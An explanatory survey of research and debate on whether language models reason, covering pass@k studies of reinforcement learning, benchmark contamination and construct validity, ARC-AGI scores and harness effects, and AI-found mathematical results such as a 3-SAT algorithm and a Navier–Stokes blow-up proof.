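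The number of attempts can decide which of two models looks better. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance on every problem in a test. After training, it has a 90% chance on 60% of the problems and no chance on the rest:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 54% |
| 16 | 28% | 60% |
| 64 | 73% | 60% |
| 256 | 99% | 60% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this pattern. They compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the earlier versions generally caught up or overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. In one experiment, they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on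 these and on 821 new ones:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues found that as reinforcement learning went on, the model solved more problems at the first attempt but fewer within 256 attempts. With repeated attempts at the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. They conclude that the base model limits what the trained model can do, and that training mainly helps it find solutions it could already produce.

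*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* suggests that reinforcement learning worked differently for Go, where programs that started from random play kept discovering new strategies, because there are vastly more possible texts than possible moves. A language model can therefore find correct solutions only by staying close to what it learned in pre-training. Imitating a stronger model did extend the range of problems a model could solve. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

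On MATH-500, models trained with each of six versions of reinforcement learning scored between 96.4% and 97.4% with 256 attempts per problem, slightly above the base model's 96.2%. These gaps amount to a few problems, but they show no narrowing in the range of problems the models could solve. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would change the results.

A later experiment supports their main finding. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. The paper finds that short training mostly teaches a model to present its work in a stable format, while longer training adds a modest improvement in reasoning.

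### Lucky answers and sound reasoning

With enough attempts, a model can also get the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Yue and colleagues allowed 1,024 attempts for each problem on this test, and a program that guessed at random would solve about 64% of the problems in that many attempts.

To guard against lucky guesses, the researchers removed AIME problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any working, and the pattern remained. They also read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest school-level problems it had solved. For 24 of them, at least one solution contained correct reasoning. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by chance.

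*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. This can lower pass@k a great deal. If a model reaches the right answer 2% of the time but reasons correctly in only a tenth of those cases, its score with 256 attempts falls from 99% to 40%. On five mathematics benchmarks, the paper compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with a version trained by reinforcement learning. The base model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, while the trained model's reasoning passed strict checks.

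The two results are compatible, because a base model can produce one good solution to a problem among many flawed ones. But another language model, with only 8 billion parameters, did the large-scale checking, and Kou and colleagues found that such judges can be unreliable. When they used one to identify where models revised their work, its results showed the opposite trend from the one human readers found.

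*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes a measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the attempts are right. In the invented example above, the base model covers every problem at τ = 1% and none at τ = 50%, while the trained model covers 60% at both. In the paper, several trained models ranked differently under this measure.

As with emergent abilities, whether reinforcement learning appears to add new reasoning depends on the metric, and different metrics suit different purposes. Someone who can reliably check answers, for example with software tests, can use a model that succeeds once in 256 attempts. Someone who can't check them has no reliable way to tell which of the 256 answers is correct.

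### Problems the base model never solves

A stronger reply to Yue and colleagues comes from ProRL, a 2025 project in which NVIDIA researchers trained a model for much longer than usual. They reported that the trained model succeeded on some tasks where the starting model had failed no matter how many attempts it made. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) presents both findings, and also reports evidence that suitable training beforehand makes reinforcement learning more effective.

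A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would still fail all 256 attempts about 8% of the time, so repeated failure on one problem doesn't prove that the model can't solve it. Failure on every problem of a certain kind is much better evidence that the model lacks the ability.

A group of failed attempts at a problem gives no training signal, so any improvement on such problems has to come from training on others, such as easier versions of the same task. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for ordering the training problems so that success on some prepares the model for others.

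### Learning to combine skills

Artificial tasks let researchers control what a model knows before reinforcement learning begins. Lifan Yuan and colleagues used such a task to argue that models learn new skills by composing old ones. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reuses 24 of their functions, each changing a string of letters in a fixed way. The prompt names the functions to apply but doesn't define them, so the model has to remember what each one does. During reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on the final string. The researchers then test the model on combinations of functions that appeared in neither stage of training.

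*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) combined a synthetic test of this kind with pass@k. One model first learned the separate skills, while another learned from examples of the combined task. Both then went through the same reinforcement learning. The second model's advantage over its version before reinforcement learning had disappeared by 32 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The first model kept its advantage even at large numbers of attempts, in a test that went up to 512. Reinforcement learning had therefore taught it to combine skills in a way that repeated sampling from its earlier version did not reproduce.

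Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a number game called Countdown. Given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, a player could answer 3 × 5 + 7. After reinforcement learning, models solved games with more numbers, and used different arrangements of operations, than they had seen in training. They learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones, and still had difficulty with expressions nested on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)).

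Other experiments found much less transfer. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69% on each, but almost always failed on problems that needed both. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. The training problems may explain the difference in transfer, because none of those in *OMEGA* combined the two skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but that training only on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

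*Select and Improve* (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning could teach a model a strategy it lacked. Before reinforcement learning, some models learned only to reason forward from what they were given, some only backward from the goal, and some learned both. All had practised on problems of two to five steps. Reinforcement learning helped them solve problems of six to nine steps, but models with only one strategy stopped improving at about 60% accuracy for forward reasoning and 50% for backward. These models made almost no progress on problems that suited the other strategy. Models that knew both strategies learned which one to use.

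### What would count as a new ability

A strict standard for showing that reinforcement learning produced new reasoning would require the base model to fail at a kind of problem, never solving it by sound reasoning in any practical number of attempts. The trained model must then reliably solve new examples, using a method that does not appear in any text it learned from.

The word "practical" is necessary because a base model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability, including a perfect solution to any problem. Improvements on single steps compound, as they do under exact-match scoring. If training raises the success rate per step from 50% to 95%, the chance of completing a 20-step solution rises from about one in a million to 36%. In practice the trained model can do something new, even though the base model could already get each step right half the time.

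*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* comes closest to meeting the standard, because the researchers controlled what the models learned first and the gain persisted over many attempts. The models learned a new way to combine skills they already had. This is a substantial ability, since a mathematical proof also depends largely on choosing known results and putting them in the right order. But there is no comparable demonstration of a model learning a basic strategy that was absent from its earlier training. *Select and Improve* looked for one but did not find it.

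Outsiders can't run the test on the leading commercial models of late 2026 because they have neither the base models nor the training data. If a model solves an open problem, the solution can't have been in its training text, but that doesn't show whether reinforcement learning created the ability to find it or made an existing ability more reliable.

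## Benchmark scores and solved open problems: how critics and proponents read them

Most public arguments about whether the leading commercial models reason start from what these models achieve. Proponents point to high test scores and, more recently, solved research problems. Critics reply that a model can produce right answers without having the ability people credit it with.

Inferring an ability from a test score assumes that the questions are new to the model, since it could otherwise have memorised the answers, and that answering them requires that ability. Test designers use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures the ability it is named after.

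### Leaked questions and fresh ones

Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share m of a test's questions and gets a share a of the rest right. Then:

score = m + (1 − m) · a

If m is 25% and a is 60%, the score is 70%. From the score alone, nobody could tell this model from one that gets 70% of new questions right.

Researchers can check for contamination by writing new questions. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues had people write GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 word problems that match GSM8K in difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's questions tended to lose more. The leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Contamination had therefore inflated some scores, but it couldn't explain most of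 what the models could do. The matched difficulty also avoids an objection to the GSM-Symbolic experiment, whose altered problems tended to use larger numbers.

Other benchmarks have proved less reliable. SWE-bench Verified consists of bug reports from real software projects, and a model solves a problem if its fix passes the project's own tests. In February 2026 OpenAI declared that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A small rise in the score could therefore come from better programming or better recall of the particular fix that the tests accept.

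Proponents reply that many tests now use questions that their designers keep secret. This prevents a model from memorising the answers, but it can still be trained on similar questions, which may raise its score without much improvement on other tasks.

### Whether the questions require the ability

Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models, and about 27% took at least some of their questions from convenient sources, such as existing exams. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and therefore uses numbers that are easy to work with. A high AIME score is a poor guide to how a model would do on a similar problem with awkward numbers.

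A test can also have shortcuts that its designers didn't notice. Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues, in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), gave models puzzles built around simple concepts, such as "inside" or "same", and asked for the rule as well as the answer. When the puzzles were presented as text, the best models matched or beat people on accuracy, but their rules often relied on superficial features and captured the intended concept less often than people's rules did. When the puzzles were presented as pictures, accuracy fell sharply, but the models still stated many correct rules that they failed to apply. Accuracy therefore overstated the models' grasp of the concepts with text and may have understated it with pictures. But the method depends on the models' own statements of their rules, and a model's account of how it got an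 answer can be wrong.

A shortcut usually works on only one test, so proponents give more weight to improvement across many unrelated tests. Ruan and colleagues fitted scaling laws to about 100 public models and found that a few common factors account for most of the differences in their benchmark scores, so a model that does well on one test tends to do well on others. Contamination of any single test does not easily explain this pattern. But the common factors need not reflect reasoning, because a developer with more compute and better data will usually do better on everything, including recall.

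### Three versions of ARC-AGI

François Chollet published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019 as a test on which memory would be little help. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids and has its own unstated rule, which turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for example by filling in each closed shape. The solver has to apply that rule to a new grid.

OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 5% of such puzzles in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computation. The second version, from 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind.

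The third version, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, explain that a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and a list of legal actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. The score compares how many actions a system takes on each level with how many people need when they first play the game. A system gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline, so it can finish a game and still lose points for taking more actions than that baseline.

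| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, private set | November 2025 | Best competition entry | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Poetiq's system, built on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% |
| ARC-AGI-2, private set | December 2026 | Fields Model, best competition entry | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best commercial model | 0.51% |
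| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% (standard), 99.9% (adapter) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% (standard) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% (standard), 100% (adapter) |

The 2025 figures come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the December 2026 figures.

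Gemini 3 Deep Think couldn't have known the answers to ARC's secret puzzles, but it had probably practised on similar ones. The puzzles encode each colour as a digit, and the ARC Prize foundation doesn't tell models in its instructions which digit stands for which colour. The foundation found that Gemini still used the right colour names in its chain of thought, which suggests that the model's training data included a good deal of ARC material. The foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), calls this a new form of contamination and argues that reasoning models still do well mainly in areas that their training covered.

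The puzzles also don't require a general-purpose reasoner. Faisal mentions a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Claude Opus 4.5 had a score close to that a year earlier, though on a different set of puzzles. A network that small can't hold much general knowledge, so a similar score is weak evidence that a system can reason in other areas.

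The games are harder to prepare for. ARC Prize states that they "can't be memorized", because nobody outside the organization has seen the hidden games. Some systems do well without training on the test games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that runs without internet access on an open model from the Qwen family. It tries a few actions at a time and records confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files it can consult later. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. The model can't have learned the rules of a new game from its training data, but it may well have learned from that data to test guesses in this way.

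### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra's two scores differ by 37 percentage points, although the model's parameters were the same. The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes each new screen to the model and returns its actions to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and compresses the record when it gets long.

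Similar effects had appeared earlier in the year, when OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and compressing long records tripled the model's score. The original low score had puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines.

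Zeng and colleagues went further and had the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games with the official harness and 95.35% with theirs. When a game scored below 80, they replayed it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. This explains part of the gain, but it can't explain most of the 82-point difference.

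Critics read the early scores as a sign that the models lacked ability. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* covered an analysis of 160 games in which two leading models scored below 1%. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the model's 7.8% "scandalous". Two months later, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. The low scores partly measured memory, because a player that forgets its own reasoning after every move will look much less capable than it is.

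The high scores have a corresponding weakness, because they measure a model and a harness together. In Zeng and colleagues' system, people decided that the model should write down the rules and test them, which is a large part of investigating an unfamiliar game. GPT-6 Astra had less of this help. According to ARC Prize, it turned the games into compact sets of logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking play. With the standard harness, the model had to rely on such notes from one move to the next, so they are better evidence of how it played than an explanation written afterwards would be. Researchers could test directly whether the notes guided its play by changing one rule in them and checking whether the next moves change to match.

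### Changing the test after a pass

With ARC-AGI-2 close to solved, the foundation is preparing a fourth version for early 2027. Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas and not just known ones. Proponents complain that whenever a machine passes a test that critics said machines couldn't pass, the critics say the test never required real reasoning and name another.

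ARC Prize can answer that its definition of general intelligence has stayed the same. It defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. No single test could establish that a machine has this ability. A test can only reveal a gap between people and machines, and once it no longer does, the designers have to look for the gap elsewhere.

Losing confidence in a test after a model passes it is fairer when there is a reason to doubt the test besides the pass itself. The 76-million-parameter network and the colour names in Gemini's chain of thought are both such reasons to doubt that grid puzzles measure general reasoning. Critics can avoid the charge of unfairness by saying in advance what they would conclude from a pass.

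### Paid freelance work

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from jobs that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as designing a building, animating a video or programming a small game. The projects took the freelancers almost 29 hours on average. Human judges compare an AI agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good.

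The best agent managed this on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

As a measure of freelance work, this test has better construct validity than most because it consists of freelance projects. Most of the projects are private, and a memorised fact or a lucky guess won't produce an acceptable floor plan. But the test leaves out jobs with a lot of client contact, such as tutoring, so the score doesn't mean that agents could do 41% of all remote work.

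Like exact match, the score gives no credit for a nearly acceptable result. In an invented example where a project has 20 independent parts and all of them must be good enough, raising the success rate per part from 83% to 95.7% would raise the share of acceptable projects from 2.4% to about 41%. The agents of 2025, at the lower rate, could already do most of the work. A client would still see the full increase in acceptable projects, but would need somebody to check everything the system delivers, because it would fail on 59% of projects.

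### An algorithm that nobody had written down

A solution to an open problem avoids the usual worry about contamination, because there is no answer to copy. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is one of the clearest cases.

The hypothesis concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The input is a logical formula such as:

(x₁ or x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₁ or x₃ or x₄) and …

Each bracket contains three variables, and the task is to determine whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every bracket true. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices, so trying them all soon takes too long. Cleverer algorithms reduce the work, but all the known ones still took exponential time. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that this was unavoidable, and that for some constant c greater than zero:

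every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps

Many theorists relied on the hypothesis to argue that other problems were hard too.

OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of its algorithm for a formula with n variables and m brackets:

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

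The notation O(…) hides constant factors, but these don't affect the result because the fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows. For any proposed c, the exponent is eventually smaller than cn, so no c works and the hypothesis is false.

The fraction shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant set to 1, it is about 0.97 for a million variables and still 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ variables, far more than any computer could store. The algorithm therefore shows what is possible but is not a practical way to solve formulas faster. Fortnow adds that it gives nothing new for other hard problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, and it leaves P versus NP open.

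Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes a separate refutation. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 with no human input, writing 14 million tokens, roughly the length of a hundred novels. That much output would cost about $560 at the public price of Claude Fable 5.2, though the internal model may cost more to run. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

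These results refute the claim that a language model can only repeat what it has read. No text contained the algorithm, and a procedure that merely produced plausible sentences would be very unlikely to find a valid one. Finding it counts as reasoning in the behavioural sense.

The model still drew on human work. Anthropic's paper cites 92 earlier publications, including research on tensors (arrays of numbers in several dimensions) and on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. Two companies also found similar results within about ten days of each other. This may be because several models can now do this kind of research, because recent human research had brought the solution within reach, as often happens when two mathematicians make the same discovery independently, or both. Reinforcement learning also taught small models to combine known ideas in new ways in artificial tasks.

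The refutation also shows that a widely used conjecture can be false. The limits on single-pass transformers depend on conjectures other than the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Its failure does not disprove them, but they are also unproved.

### What a proof checker settles

Both companies' refutations come with versions in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. The text's persuasiveness and authorship don't affect the result, so the fluent nonsense that worried critics of earlier models can't pass.

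People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) makes this point about the new proof. For example, Fortnow notes that the Lean version has a slightly weaker bound than the written paper, though it is still enough to refute the hypothesis. The researchers Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs.

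A result can be correct even if people don't understand it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", which experts must still turn into understanding. OpenAI arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to study the refutation. The site that hosts Anthropic's paper labels it as mostly AI-generated text of which humans understand "some parts".

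A checked proof also doesn't show how the model found it. The model may have followed a general method, or tried a great many combinations until one worked. To find out, researchers would have to apply the kind of experiment they have done on Claude's two-step answers to millions of tokens of work. Readers also can't tell from a proof how often the model fails. If a company tries 1,000 open problems and announces only the ten that its model solved, readers don't learn that the success rate was 1%. Formalising a known proof is a different achievement from finding a new one. Anthropic reports that its newest model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, which is hard, but the mathematical ideas in that proof already existed.

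### Ten thousand agents and a disputed idea

Search played a much larger part in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning the equations give infinite speeds after a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

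Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours (*"Why would you ruin your career?"*). If all of them ran the whole time, they did about 100 years of work in total. If each agent had only a 0.05% chance of finding a proof and all worked independently, the pass@k formula gives a 99.3% chance that at least one would succeed. The agents did not work independently, and nobody has published their individual success rates, so the calculation only illustrates how a system can be very capable even when each agent usually fails.

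The origin of the central idea is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up their method after hearing about the unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the two months before couldn't have influenced its model.

The dispute extends the contamination problem from answers to methods. The finished proof was not in any training data, but a hint about which approach to try can save a mathematician years. If people supplied the hint, the agents carried out someone else's plan, which would still be a remarkable feat of reasoning but a smaller one. Lean can verify the proof but not where the idea came from. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of blow-up with no outside force, also with heavy use of AI, and that proof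 doesn't show which contributions were human either.

Records of the work would help show what people contributed. In August 2026, Anthropic published detailed transcripts along with the proof of a result about the Riemann zeta function. It reports that Claude's early responses were sceptical of the finding and that the model reached the full result after "some encouraging prompts". Encouragement contains no mathematics, but it tells a model to continue a line of thought it might have dropped, and someone had to decide that this line was worth pursuing.

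### Work without an answer key

Most work has no automatic check. Proofs and programs do, which helps developers train models and helps users pick out the successful attempts.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and consider AI a transformative technology. But they argue that there is a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. Most evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research use the first kind of task. When Kapoor and colleagues had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers.

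Leading conferences also reject most papers by people, so a rejection alone wouldn't mean much. A fair assessment would compare the agents' papers with those of human researchers who had the same time and resources. Still, a clear rejection by experts is hard to reconcile with the idea that a system able to refute a famous conjecture can do any kind of research.

Only people can judge the projects in the *Remote Labor Index*, yet the best score rose about sixteenfold in thirteen months, so agents are improving quickly at some work that a program cannot check. However, a freelance project comes with a brief that states what the client wants, whereas an open-ended research project includes deciding what is worth finding out. How well agents do may depend less on whether a computer can check the result than on whether someone has said beforehand what a good result would be. People had stated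 the open problems in mathematics precisely long before any model worked on them.

### Positions after the results

Some of the people who changed their minds do not usually take part in this debate. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved a problem that Donald Knuth, one of the founders of computer science, had been working on for several weeks. Knuth called this a "dramatic advance in automatic deduction and creative problem solving" and wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

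Emily Bender hasn't revised her position. *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”* (Bender and Muldowney, August 2026) still describes chatbots as "synthetic text extruding machines". The essay is mostly about the technology's harms, but the label fits Bender's older argument that meaning depends on a speaker's intentions, and no mathematical result could count against that argument.

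Gary Marcus accepts the achievements but doubts that they generalise. After language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, Marcus and Ernest Davis wrote that "even very successful mathematicians and scientists" might list such a medal on their CVs for life. Marcus had also defended Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which reasoning models seemed to collapse on simple games. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) finds it puzzling that reasoning models then won medals at something far harder. The two results are consistent if a model's reliability depends heavily on what it has practised. That described the models of 2025 well, but it fits less well now that their successors learn unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people, at least when the harness lets them keep their reasoning.

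Melanie Mitchell, David Krakauer and John Krakauer propose economy of ideas and effort as a criterion for intelligence. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would be an example of capability without economy. The 3-SAT result fits that description less well, since one model found the algorithm in 14 million tokens after human theorists had believed for 25 years that none existed. The low token count doesn't prove that the idea behind the algorithm is compact, but simpler proofs appeared within days, which suggests that it is.

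Kapoor and colleagues' position is the easiest to test. They say that agents can't yet do open-ended research, and they plan to repeat their evaluation regularly as the models improve. If expert reviewers start accepting the agents' papers, the claim will have been wrong or will have held only briefly.
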